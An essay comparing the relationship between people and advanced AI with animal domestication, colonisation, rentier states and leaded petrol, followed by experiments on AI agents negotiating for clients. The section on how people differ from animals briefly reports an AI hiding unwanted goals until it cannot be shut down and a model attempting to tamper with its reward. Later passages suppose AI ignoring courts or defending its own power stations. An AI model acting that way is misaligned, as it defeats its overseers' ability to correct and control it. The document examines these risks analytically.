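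Machines could replace human work as they replaced the work of horses, but a horse's owner also controlled its food, its land and whether it had foals. Most adults control these things for themselves. They may also have savings or a pension, and some own shares in the companies that make the machines. The comparison is therefore closest for people who have no property and no government willing to support them. It would become closer for everyone else if AI systems or their owners could outbid people for land and energy.

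### Mitochondria and domesticated species

Some very unequal partnerships have lasted. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Domesticated plants and animals have lived with people for thousands of years. Mohseni considers both as objections to his claim that a partnership between people and AI would break down as AI grew more capable.

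He replies that such relationships last for one of two reasons. In some, the stronger partner still needs the weaker one. Most mitochondrial genes have moved to the nucleus of the host cell, which puts the host in control, but nearly all hosts still need their mitochondria. One exception, the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides*, acquired another way to carry out an essential function of its mitochondrion and then lost the mitochondrion altogether.

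In some partnerships between species, the stronger partner controls the weaker one's reproduction. Farmers decide which cattle breed, how many calves to raise and when to slaughter them. The partnership may last indefinitely, but the farmer sets its terms. Mohseni says that people would be the domesticated partner in the equivalent relationship with AI, which is the outcome that those hoping for a lasting partnership want to avoid.

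Whether domestication benefits an animal depends on the measure. Biologists judge a mutualism by fitness, roughly the number of surviving offspring, and chickens have done extremely well by that measure. Mohseni instead judges a mutualism by how well off each party is. A large population of people with an AI in charge could be a biological success and still be much worse off than people were before AI.

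For now, AI systems fit the role of the domesticated species better than people do, because developers choose which AI systems to copy. People would become the domesticated side only if AI systems took over that choice and gained control of what people need to raise children. People might also foresee their partner's growing control and agree on a way to prevent it, which neither mitochondria nor cattle could do.

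### Invasive species and unintended extinctions

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues compare AI with an invasive species. They accept that different species and groups of people often cooperate. But they argue that cooperation usually requires enough mutual benefit, and that agreements are most stable when each side can seriously harm the other. For example, two countries with nuclear weapons may keep the peace because each could destroy the other. If one found a reliable way to win, that reason for peace would disappear.

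A predator that eats only one kind of prey cannot hunt it to extinction and survive, but a predator that eats several kinds can wipe out one and live on the rest. Similarly, an AI that needed some human workers would not necessarily need any particular group of them.

Bengio and colleagues think invasive species are a closer match for AI than predators are. A predator and its prey live in different ways, but companies design AI to do what people already do. When an invader is better at using the same resources, the native species usually ends up in a smaller role, if it survives.

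AI and people compete for things such as jobs, electricity and land. But unlike an invasive mussel, which spreads without anyone's permission, an AI system runs on computers that someone has to buy and power. At present, AI spreads largely because people want to use it. The comparison with invasive species would be much stronger for systems that could earn money, rent computers and copy themselves without human approval.

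Bengio and colleagues also point to the many species that people are driving to extinction without intending to. People who clear a forest for crops may destroy the only habitat of a frog they have never heard of. They want the land, and they give the frog little or no weight in deciding what to do with it. They do not want to use the frog or compete with it for food.

This mechanism applies to AI more easily than the others because it doesn't require human appetites or a wish to dominate. An AI would only have to change the physical world on a large scale, give little weight to the people affected, and face no effective resistance. But each of these conditions could fail. An AI that worked mainly on software might have few physical effects, and people could object to a construction project in ways that other animals cannot.

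### How people differ from animals

Comparisons with how humans treat animals could all be too pessimistic about how AI systems will treat people. Animals had no influence over what humans came to value, but people can influence what AI systems value by choosing their training data, rewarding some behaviours over others, and testing the results before release. Unlike animals, people can also speak, make contracts and own property, and they still own the computers that AI runs on.

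The usual reply is that training does not guarantee that an AI will have the goals its developers intended. Developers adjust a large network of numbers until its answers score well, rather than writing its goals line by line, and they cannot simply read its goals from the result. Bengio and colleagues warn that an AI can learn a different goal that happens to produce exactly the intended behaviour throughout training and testing, which they call goal misgeneralisation.

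Suppose a company trains an AI agent to buy houses at fair prices, and every seller in the tests has a lawyer. The agent might learn to offer a fair price, or the lowest price the seller will accept. In the tests, the lawyers reject unfair offers, so both goals produce the same deals. The difference appears only when the agent meets a seller who has no lawyer and does not understand the contract, so the tests don't protect the sellers with the least bargaining power.

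Bengio and colleagues add that an AI with unwanted goals might hide them while people could still shut it down, so good behaviour in tests would not prove that it was safe. Having an AI imitate people might not help either, because people can be selfish and deceptive. They cite a developer's report that one model had tried and failed to tamper with its own reward. They say the likelihood of a catastrophe is unknown, and base their case for caution on how severe it would be. Their argument shows that people could fail to use their advantage over animals, not that they will.

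People can use speech to object, organise and propose deals, but Hume's creatures could reason too, and it did not help them once nobody had to listen. Contracts and property also depend on someone who will enforce them. Hume wrote that "Our permission is the only tenure" by which his creatures held anything. People start from a far better position, since they already own the land and run the courts. They could lose that position only if AI systems or their controllers became able to ignore those courts. People can also foresee this possibility and prepare for it, which no animal could do.

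### Whether a kind master would be enough

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that people would lose something important even if training worked and a very powerful AI treated everyone well. He begins with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that, if people were lucky, computers might "decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow objects to people being in the position of a pet, even with a kind owner.

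He relies on Philip Pettit's account of freedom. On this account, people are unfree if someone has the power to interfere with their choices without having to consider their interests, even if that person never uses it. A more common view is that people are free as long as nobody stops them from doing what they choose. Pettit calls this kind of power domination. A dictator who never mistreats anyone still dominates the population, and an owner dominates a dog that is allowed to roam the house, because the owner could lock it up tomorrow.

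Sparrow argues that power is compatible with freedom only if the people who live under it can contest its decisions effectively. The argument is a reply to the objection that a friendly AI would interfere only for people's good, so its power would not be arbitrary. Citizens can argue with a democratic government, vote it out and, as a last resort, overthrow it. An AI might listen to people's objections, but if they had no way to stop it, they would still depend on its goodwill.

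A harder case for Sparrow is an AI that would never want to harm people. He admits that this case strains ordinary ideas about freedom, but he still thinks people would be unfree if the AI could harm them at will, even if it never did. They would be free only if the AI's design made it impossible for it to act against them. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. Permanently fixing its motives would also be dangerous, because its idea of what people need might be wrong or become outdated.

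Pettit's "eyeball test" asks whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects that people would fail this test with a superintelligence. They might try to please the machine as dogs try to please their owners, and find it hard to make plans because those plans would depend on its mood. He concludes that researchers worried about superintelligence should reconsider whether to build it, instead of concentrating on making it friendly.

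Sparrow identifies a loss that would not show up in a person's income or health. Someone living comfortably under an unaccountable AI might have a much higher payoff in Mohseni's basic model than before, but would still be dominated. Someone who accepts the more common view of freedom could deny that anything had been lost. Others might agree that it was a loss but accept it in return for, say, a cure for a fatal illness. Sparrow concedes that in some circumstances people should agree to become an AI's pet.

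The same reasoning applies when AI remains a tool. If a few people controlled an AI that nobody else could resist, everyone else would be living by their permission, even if those few used the AI generously.

### AI on farms today

Farmers already use AI to manage animals. In precision livestock farming, sensors collect data about animals and software analyses it. An article in Undark by members of an animal advocacy group says that this currently involves fewer robots and more surveillance cameras and sensors. Devices can measure a cow's temperature, track how much it eats, or detect that it has started to limp.

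Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch describe an insect farm that the British company Better Origin built in a shipping container. AI controls feeding, growth and slaughter, while the owner adds food waste and needs no experience with the animals.

Supporters say the technology can improve animals' lives. Software can watch continuously, whereas a worker may miss a sick pig among thousands. Early detection could stop a disease from spreading or let a farmer treat an injured animal sooner. Location trackers could let cattle roam instead of living on a tether, and automatic sensors could replace some unpleasant handling. Because sick and dead animals cost money, farmers might adopt these systems without a law requiring them to.

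Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch think some of these gains are real but doubt that individual care will reach most animals, because a farm has little reason to tailor treatment to a chicken it will slaughter at six weeks. They are more concerned that AI could give the biggest cost advantage to the farms with the worst conditions. Some farms keep chickens in cages stacked four high, and workers have to climb up through foul air to find the sick and dead birds. Automatic monitoring would remove much of that work.

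A system can therefore improve conditions on every farm that uses it and still make the average animal worse off. In the following illustration, a higher score means a better life. AI makes life in cages slightly better but also makes cages cheaper, so farms that use them gain market share.

| | Score in cages | Score in barns | Share of chickens in cages | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2 | 6 | 50% | 4.0 |
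| After AI | 3 | 6 | 80% | 3.6 |

Lower costs could also increase the number of farmed animals. If AI reduced each chicken's suffering by a tenth but made meat so cheap that farms raised 30% more chickens, total suffering would rise by 17%. The real outcome could be better or worse, depending on how far costs fall and how much more meat people buy.

Companies can also choose which problems their systems detect. A detector that notices more injuries will usually raise more false alarms, so someone has to decide how sensitive to make it. Bird flu could ruin a farm, whereas a hen's broken bone costs the farm very little. Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch warn that a company could truthfully advertise AI monitoring for fractures while setting the system to report only the worst ones.

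In the policy brief *Ethical concerns of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications in livestock farming*, Baxter, Reeves and colleagues (2025) warn that systems trained on inaccurate data may lead farmers to make bad decisions, or none at all. They suggest that farmers' lack of confidence may explain why adoption has lagged behind the technology. They want developers to put livestock systems through quality checks like those for new medical technology before selling them.

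Werkheiser (2024), in *The shape of welfare*, argues that people who disagree about the effects of this technology sometimes agree on the facts but use different concepts of welfare. For example, a caged hen with no disease may be doing well if welfare means health, but badly if it includes being able to walk about and scratch the ground.

Animal advocates also disagree about strategy. Tucker-Davis (2025), in *Why Promoting Precision Livestock Farming is a Strategic Mistake for Animal Advocates*, argues that supporting the technology for its short-term benefits would entrench factory farming. Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch think a complete ban is unrealistic because farming software would be hard to separate from other software. They imagine a sanctuary that uses the same cameras and collars only to care for its animals, and see little wrong with it. They think the danger comes from using AI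 to make money from animals without ethical limits.

One set of proposals would bar farms from using AI to justify keeping animals more densely or moving them into cages. Companies would have to publish the welfare problems their systems detect and what they do about them, and would be accountable for problems they ignored. Farmers would keep making the decisions they make now, instead of following settings chosen at a head office. Publishing the data could be especially useful to animals, which cannot report their own injuries, but only if regulators or customers acted on it.

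## Comparisons with colonised peoples, resource-rich states and industrial pollution

The Native peoples of North America bargained over prices, formed alliances, signed treaties and sometimes won in court, but by the end of the 19th century they had lost nearly all their land. Cases like this are closer to the relationship between people and AI than the animal cases are, because the weaker side, unlike animals, could make a deal and the stronger side often wanted one.

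### Furs and land in North America

European settlers and Native Americans traded for centuries, though some people in debates about AI claim that the settlers hardly traded and simply took what they wanted. Native hunters exchanged beaver pelts and deerskins for metal tools, cloth and guns. For part of the 17th century, Massachusetts accepted wampum, the shell beads that coastal peoples made, as legal tender.

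Settlers also bought land, and the legal scholar Stuart Banner argued in a 2005 book that they acquired much more of it by purchase than by conquest. The historian Eric Foner, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books (*How the Indians Lost Their Land*, 2006), agreed that purchases were common and that there were good reasons for them. The early settlers were too weak to take the land, and while France and England were competing for Native allies, an English land grab would have helped the French. Native sellers got goods that only settlers could supply, and after epidemics had killed much of their population, they owned more land than they could use. By the 1760s, one dealer complained that it was hard to get land from them "without paying too much for it".

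Native Americans' position worsened after American independence. Britain had banned settlement west of the Appalachians in 1763, though settlers and speculators, including George Washington, ignored the ban. Independence removed even this weak restraint. The new governments answered to voters who wanted Native land, and the federal government expected to raise much of its income by selling it. At first it claimed the land without paying, but this led to constant and expensive wars, so by the 1790s it was buying land again.

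A purchase can leave the seller worse off. Suppose, for example, that a tribe values its land at 30, including the furs it can sell from it. The settlers would lose the fur trade whether they bought the land or seized it.

| | Few settlers | Many settlers |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the land to settlers | 15 | 50 |
| Value of the fur trade to settlers | 5 | 5 |
| Cost of winning a war | 20 | 20 |
| Gain from seizing the land | −10 | 25 |
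| Most they would pay for it | 10 | 20 |

When there are few settlers, they offer at most 10 for the land, the tribe refuses, and both sides continue to trade furs. When there are many, they will pay up to 20 to avoid a war. The tribe would lose everything in that war, so it sells for 20 or less, although the land is worth 30 to it. If the settlers could not win, they would have to pay between 30 and 45. The fur trade still benefits both sides, but it would deter an attack only if it were worth more than 30 to the settlers.

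The example also helps explain why historians disagree about what to call these transactions. In 1794 the American army defeated a Native force at the Battle of Fallen Timbers, and a treaty then transferred most of Ohio to the United States for a fee. After the Creek War of 1814, Andrew Jackson imposed a treaty that took much of Georgia and Alabama. Foner regards such treaties as conquest, and notes that Banner gives no figures for his claim that purchase was more common. The government did pay, but the price reflected what it could have taken by force.

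Settlers also controlled the law that defined ownership. In 1823 the Supreme Court held that Native Americans had only a "right of occupancy" and did not fully own their land. Foner considers this control over the law as important as military strength. Property rights might likewise fail to protect people from a much stronger AI, since the protection depends on who interprets those rights as well as on who enforces them.

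Trade could even cause a war. According to an essay in Harper's Magazine, tensions over furs and wampum in the 1630s led English settlers and their Native allies to attack the Pequots of southern New England. They burned a Pequot fort and killed at least 300 people there. Together, the war and the massacre may have killed two-thirds of the Pequots.

### The Atlantic slave trade

In North America the weaker side was at least a party to the bargain, but the people who suffered most in the Atlantic slave trade were themselves being sold. African rulers and merchants sold captives to European traders for cloth, metal, guns and alcohol. Neither side could easily have robbed the other. For most of the period, tropical diseases and strong African states kept Europeans close to the coast, so they had to pay for captives. Between the 16th and 19th centuries, ships carried about 12.5 million captives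 away from Africa, and nearly 2 million of them died at sea.

A balance of power therefore protected the buyers and sellers but not the captives. Similarly, rival AI systems, or an AI and a government, might deal fairly with each other at the expense of people who had no part in the agreement.

Plantation owners in the Americas depended on the captives' work but could force them to do it, so being needed gave the captives much less leverage than free workers have.

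The slave trade ended partly because people who were not enslaved objected to it. British campaigners organised petitions and boycotted sugar grown by enslaved people, and Parliament outlawed the trade in 1807 and slavery in most British colonies in 1833. Enslaved people also made slavery harder to maintain by revolting. In Haiti they overthrew their masters and won independence in 1804, and a large revolt in Jamaica in 1831 helped convince Parliament that slavery could not last. Historians still disagree about how much conscience, revolt and economic change each contributed to abolition.

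The terms of abolition reflected how little bargaining power the victims had. Parliament paid slave owners £20 million in compensation and paid nothing to the people they had enslaved.

### How far the colonial comparison applies to AI

Bengio and colleagues write that large power imbalances between human groups have generally turned out badly for the weaker side. Colonial history has many examples, but some of its causes would be absent with AI.

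The Native population within the present borders of the United States fell from millions to about 250,000 by 1900, and epidemics caused much of that fall. They also weakened the survivors' position in later negotiations, so the outcome was worse than unequal bargaining alone would have produced.

Europeans often fought alongside Native peoples who had their own reasons for attacking a neighbour, as in the Pequot War. Native peoples also used European rivalries to get better terms while France and Britain both needed them. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who expects competition between AI companies or between countries to protect the public, but the protection lasted only as long as the rivalry. France gave up most of its North American territory in 1763, and Britain lost its colonies south of Canada in 1783.

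Many settlers also wanted a farm of their own to free themselves from landlords and employers, and many despised the people who already lived there. An AI might feel neither ambition nor contempt, but it could still want land for power stations, and what the stronger side wants can matter more than how it feels. Foner points out that the French and Spanish empires had few European settlers and were more interested in trade or in Native labour, while the English mainly wanted land and displaced the original inhabitants far more thoroughly. Spanish rule was still often brutal, so needing people's labour did not guarantee that they were treated well. An AI might resemble the Spanish empire if it needed human workers, or the English colonies if it needed only land and energy.

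Some weaker countries remained independent. Ethiopia bought modern rifles from Europe and defeated an Italian invasion in 1896. Siam, now Thailand, gave up territory but survived between British and French colonies, partly because each empire preferred a buffer to a shared border. These cases suggest that a gap in technology does not determine the outcome, but both countries had leverage because Ethiopia could inflict heavy losses and Siam was useful to two rivals.

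Democracy in the United States gave power to people who wanted Native Americans' land and did not help Native Americans themselves, most of whom could not vote until the 20th century. Voting could similarly protect the citizens of a country that leads in AI but do little for foreigners harmed by its AI systems.

### Governments that do not need their citizens' taxes

Colonial powers harmed people they wanted to displace or exploit. A government may also neglect its own citizens simply because it does not need their money. Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" if its government gets most of its revenue from foreign payments, usually for oil, that few of its citizens help to earn. Such a government can spend without relying on taxes, so citizens have less opportunity to demand a say in return for paying taxes.

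*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI. If AI did most of the work, governments would lose their financial reason to invest in ordinary people, who could then influence those in charge only by voting or rebelling.

Suppose a government spends $50,000 on training an engineer and later collects an extra $80,000 in taxes from her, so the training pays for itself. If AI reduced her earnings so much that the extra taxes came to only $10,000, the government would lose $40,000 on the training. It might still fund the training because voters wanted it, but it would no longer have a financial reason to.

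Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, for two reasons. Oil eventually runs out, so governments have reason to develop other industries that employ people. Oil states also still need soldiers and officials, many of whom AI might replace.

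The outcome is harder to predict with AI than with oil because an oil field cannot move, while an AI company might threaten to take its computers to another country if a government taxed it heavily. Governments might then collect too little from AI to fund themselves. They would still want citizens' taxes, but citizens without wages would have little to pay.

### The evidence on oil

*The Intelligence Curse* relies on the "resource curse", the claim that natural wealth often makes a country poorer, more corrupt or less democratic. In *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, Ross (2013) reviews the evidence and finds it strongest for oil. Oil wealth seems to prolong dictatorships, increase some kinds of corruption and make civil war more likely in poorer countries. One analysis he cites combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil had a negative effect on democracy. He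 also reports that no dictatorship with a high income from oil and gas had successfully become a democracy since 1960.

Ross is less sure why. The usual explanation is that rulers can lower taxes and buy off opponents, but they could also spend the money on repression, or try harder to stay in office because it has become so lucrative. A field experiment by Paler in an Indonesian district supports part of the usual explanation. Prompting people to think of public money as coming from taxes led them to monitor officials more closely, while presenting it as a windfall did not. Because the experiment tested only how citizens respond, it could not show whether officials lose interest in citizens who pay no taxes.

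The link between oil and dictatorship might also be misleading. A badly governed country may fail to develop other industries and so depend on oil, in which case bad government causes the dependence. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to deal with such problems by following countries over a much longer period, going back to 1800. They compared each country with itself at other times, which removes the effect of permanent differences between countries. The link then disappeared or reversed.

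Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that foreign companies took most of the profits from oil until governments nationalised the industry in the 1970s. A curse that works through government revenue would therefore not show up in earlier data. When they allowed the effect of oil to differ after 1980, they found a link again in Haber and Menaldo's own data. If they are right, it matters who receives the income from AI as well as how much there is.

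Smith and Waldner argue in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that even in recent decades the curse has been overwhelmingly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Mexico and Indonesia both produced a lot of oil and became democracies around the end of the 20th century, though Ross could reply that Mexico's oil income was modest for its population. Oil money arguably helped Venezuela stay democratic for decades, and Smith and Waldner think oil may also have helped some new democracies survive.

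Oil may help an existing dictatorship last, but Ross finds no consensus that it destroys established democracies. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than people often make about AI. For countries that already hold free elections, the more relevant question is whether AI would destroy democracy, which oil mostly has not done.

### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

*Position*, which proposes taxing AI, says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments do not need them. This is badly wrong for Oman, where child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births to 9 between 1971 and 2010, one of the fastest declines in the world. Equatorial Guinea had a similar natural resource income per person and had also been under one ruler since the 1970s, yet its rate fell only from 263 to 109, and most of its people remained extremely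 poor.

Eibl and Hertog (2024), in *From Rents to Welfare*, attribute the difference to the threats that rulers faced. They argue that rulers of oil states buy popular support with welfare when they face threats like the left-wing rebellion that Oman's government fought in the 1960s and 1970s. They tested the idea on Oman and on countries around the world. If they are right, people benefited from being able to endanger the government even when it did not need their taxes.

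Drago and Laine accept the finding but doubt that such concessions would last, especially if AI removed the threat of revolt. Oman's rulers kept expanding public services for decades after the rebellion ended, which suggests that concessions can outlast the danger, but another rebellion was still possible during that time.

Norway gives its citizens far more than security requires. It has saved much of its oil income in a public fund that Drago and Laine value at more than $300,000 per person. When it discovered oil in the 1960s, Norway was already a stable democracy with an efficient civil service, low corruption and a free press. Drago and Laine take this as evidence that a country can escape the resource curse if it builds strong institutions before the money arrives. They also cite research finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already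 fairly democratic did not.

One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that its comparison of Norway with the Democratic Republic of the Congo can't prove that institutions made the difference, because the countries differ in too many other ways. The objection is fair, since they also differed in wealth, education and experience of war. Drago and Laine replied with historical research on how governments change when they stop needing taxes. In 19th-century Peru, for example, the government sold guano (bird droppings used as fertiliser), abolished other taxes and never modernised how it raised money. Such histories are more informative than a comparison of two countries, but Peru's institutions were already weak before the guano boom.

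Norway is also a limited test of the argument about AI. About 70% of its government's revenue comes from sources other than oil and gas, and the country needs its workers. Nobody knows whether its institutions would be as generous if citizens contributed almost nothing, because no democracy has been in that position.

### Leaded petrol

Children have almost no leverage over any industry, but governments eventually protected them from lead in petrol. In 1921, engineers at General Motors found that a small amount of a lead compound stopped engines from "knocking", which happens when fuel burns unevenly. Alcohol also worked, but the lead additive was easier to patent and control. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up a joint company, Ethyl, to sell it, and the chemical company DuPont manufactured it. Drivers got more powerful engines, and these companies shared the profits.

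The lead left through the exhaust as fine particles. People breathed them in, and small children also swallowed them with dust from their hands. Lead can damage a developing brain without causing any obvious illness, so parents could not see that a child had lost a few points of IQ. Toddlers could not object, and even if their parents had known about the harm, each family would have had to bargain with thousands of drivers.

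Early warnings about leaded petrol came in 1924, when five workers died of lead poisoning at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, and New York City and several other places banned the fuel. The Surgeon General, the chief public health officer of the United States, appointed a committee, which briefly studied drivers and garage workers. It found no good grounds for a ban but recommended further research. The study had looked for signs of poisoning in grown men, so it could not have detected subtle harm to children. The companies then paid for most of the further research for about forty years.

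Independent scientists challenged the industry in the 1960s. The geochemist Clair Patterson argued in 1965 that people's bodies contained far more lead than was natural, and later studies linked low levels of lead to lower intelligence in children. In 1973 the new US Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol, after an environmental group sued to make it act. Ethyl sued to block the order and lost narrowly in 1976, when a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could act on a significant risk without proof of harm. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by more than a third over the next four years.

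By then, some powerful carmakers had their own reason to want unleaded fuel. They needed catalytic converters to meet new limits on other pollutants, and lead ruins the converters. General Motors had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, so it lost nothing when sales of the additive fell.

The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, but the lead additive was still on sale in many poorer countries. In 2010 the chemical company Innospec admitted bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying it. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021, almost a century after the fuel first went on sale.

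Children thus gained protection without gaining bargaining power, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Almost everyone breathed the same air, including the families of the judges, officials and executives involved. Refiners had good substitutes for the additive, and switching cost them little compared with the harm the additive did. People may get less help when the decision-makers don't know anyone who is harmed, or when ending the harm would mean giving up something very valuable.

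### Whether the same protectors could restrain advanced AI

Each of the groups that acted against lead depended on something that AI might weaken.

| Protector | What it did about lead | What it needed | How AI might weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | Measured the harm | Independent funding and access to evidence | AI companies control most of the evidence about their own systems |
| Regulators | Limited the lead in petrol | Expertise and political support | Officials come to depend on AI companies for advice or revenue |
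| Courts | Upheld the limits | Companies that obey rulings | An AI becomes able to ignore a ruling |
| Campaigners and voters | Sued and demanded action | Public attention and fair elections | AI persuasion drowns them out |

These harms are not inevitable, and AI could also help a regulator inspect thousands of factories or a small charity analyse medical records that only a large company could once afford to study. Ethyl's long control over research on lead suggests that the outcome depends on whether independent scientists can get the same tools and data as the companies.

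The evidence on oil suggests another danger, that governments could come to depend on AI companies for revenue. Ethyl paid only a tiny fraction of American taxes, so the government could damage its business without losing much revenue. If a few AI companies supplied a third of a government's revenue, restricting them would threaten the money for schools and pensions. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a more extreme but unlikely outcome, in which AI concentrates the world economy so much that democratic institutions break down.

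People without leverage also need others to care about them, and that can depend on what powerful people read. In a discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, one participant suggested that European kings gave up some of their power partly because critics such as Voltaire convinced them. Louis XVI's court tolerated Voltaire's hostile opinions because few writers who flattered kings were as witty. A ruler with AI could have any number of witty writers who agreed with him. The participant was still fairly hopeful, because critics would have AI too and might be more persuasive when they were right.

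The lead industry obeyed the courts because the state could close its refineries and seize its assets. If an AI agent could defend its own power stations, officials might care just as much about its victims but be unable to help them.

### Whether these cases are chosen for their bad endings

People can cite slavery to argue that the strong exploit the weak, or Norway to argue the opposite, but neither example shows how often each outcome occurs. If 30 out of 100 very unequal relationships ended in disaster, those 30 would still provide enough examples to fill a long book.

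A fairer method would be to choose cases by how they began, before looking at how they turned out. A researcher could list relationships in which one side was much stronger, wanted something the other side had, and could have taken it. The list would have to include countries that escaped colonisation and oil states that treated their citizens well. It would also include Botswana, which has held regular elections since independence in 1966 while earning much of its income from diamonds, and the 1987 Montreal Protocol to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which protects many people who were not yet born when it was agreed.

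The comparison should also include everyday cases. Rich countries spend large sums on people who are too young, ill or disabled to work, some of whom can neither vote nor protest. Concern for these people clearly has some effect even when they have no leverage. However, most of them have relatives who vote, and workers pay for their support partly because they expect to be old or ill themselves one day, which an AI would not expect.

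A search for cases can miss bad outcomes as well as good ones. Peoples who disappeared left few records, and scientists cannot list pollutants whose effects they have not yet noticed. Smith and Waldner's dispute with other researchers is partly about this kind of error. They argue that the small oil monarchies of the Persian Gulf make the resource curse look stronger than it is because researchers count only the states that survived.

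The cases are also less independent than they appear, because the same few empires, with similar weapons and beliefs, colonised hundreds of peoples. Counting each people as a separate case would exaggerate the evidence. The outcome of a case may also depend on the date at which it is assessed. Native Americans numbered about four million in the 2000 census, and in 2001 a court in New York awarded the Cayuga Nation $248 million for land that the state had taken illegally two centuries earlier. A higher court overturned the award in 2005, partly because the claim had come too late.

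Better sampling of historical cases could show how often, and under what conditions, powerful people have restrained themselves, but it would not turn up a case in which the stronger side needed no people at all.

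## Experiments in which AI agents bargain for unequal clients

Coase accepted that the costs of negotiating often prevent a bargain, and AI agents could reduce those costs. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) notes that some economists foresee a "Coasean Singularity", in which agents reach efficient, tailored agreements at very little cost. Someone who could never afford a lawyer might have an agent negotiate with a landlord or a polluting factory. In the paper's tests, however, self-interested agents performed poorly when the two sides were in unequal positions.

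The landlord may also have a better agent, and researchers have run experiments to measure how much that matters. In most of them, both sides can refuse to trade, and neither can punish the other for refusing. The experiments therefore test differences in skill much more than differences in leverage.

### A market for employees' belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long classified-ads market that the company ran for staff in its San Francisco office in December 2025. Each of the 69 volunteers had a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and how they wanted their agents to behave. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone. Afterwards the volunteers met to hand over the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

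Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, with the same volunteers and the same belongings. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each volunteer had an even chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The volunteers carried out the deals from only one market, an all-Opus one in which agents had struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. They learned which market was real, and that the models differed, only after completing a survey.

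| Outcome | Difference when the agent was Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | About 2 more |
| Chance that a listed item sold | About 7 percentage points higher, but possibly by chance |
| Price received, 44 items that each model sold once | $3.64 higher |
| Price received, estimated from all 782 deals | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid, estimated from all 782 deals | $2.45 lower |

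Press accounts give two figures for the sellers' gap, $3.64 and $2.68, and The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports both. The $3.64 comes from items that sold in both mixed markets, through an Opus agent in one and a Haiku agent in the other. This comparison doesn't adjust for the buyer's agent, so part of the gap could arise because the Opus seller happened to meet a weaker one. The $2.68 comes from a statistical model that covers all four markets and does adjust for the buyer's agent, so it is probably the better estimate of what a stronger selling agent adds.

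The median item sold for $12, so either gap is large compared with a typical price. Some individual gaps were much larger. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when an Opus agent sold it and $38 when a Haiku agent did. Anthropic cautions that prices exist only for items that sold, and that the estimates may overstate the effect if Opus agents found better opportunities. Finding better opportunities would also benefit a client, but it is a different skill from haggling.

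Anthropic assigned the models at random, so the difference between them very likely caused the gap in prices. It is less clear how far the result applies elsewhere, because the participants were a small group of volunteers trading with colleagues they would see again. They also worked for Anthropic, which made both models, designed and analysed the test, and sells access to the stronger model.

### Whether clients notice, and whether instructions help

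People with weaker agents got worse prices but did not rate their deals as less fair. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 in the middle, deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by the weaker Haiku agents averaged 4.06. An average near 4 can include deals rated unfair in opposite directions, since ratings of 2 and 6 also average 4. But satisfaction with individual deals did not differ significantly between the two groups either.

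Participants also ranked their overall results from the four markets. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. With so few people, that split could easily be due to chance, so the survey cannot show whether a larger group would have noticed a difference. Some people may also have had good reasons to prefer their Haiku results. For example, someone who wants to get rid of a desk may care more about selling it than about getting $3 more for it.

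If clients cannot tell that their agent negotiates badly, competition will protect them less, because a client who thinks the price was fair has no reason to switch agents or complain.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively did not significantly change the chance of selling an item or the price that buyers paid. Sellers with aggressive agents received about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices, the remaining difference was not significant.

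Other research suggests that instructions can matter. Anthropic acknowledges that its finding is in some tension with work by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's characteristics and prompting strategies affected how well their agents performed. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) cites an open competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between agents, which identified prompting strategy as a central influence on the results. The competitors were trying to write winning prompts, whereas Anthropic's staff mostly described a style in a short interview. If that explains the difference, clients who can pay for expert prompts may have an advantage even when everyone uses the same model.

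Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel in which agents traded books on behalf of employees in six offices. Anthropic re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model mattered more than the instructions. After a five-minute chat with a client, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with the client's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The markets fell short mainly because agents knew too little about their clients, not because they traded badly. A better model would not fully solve that problem for clients with little time to explain what they want.

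### The cost of a weaker agent when buying and selling

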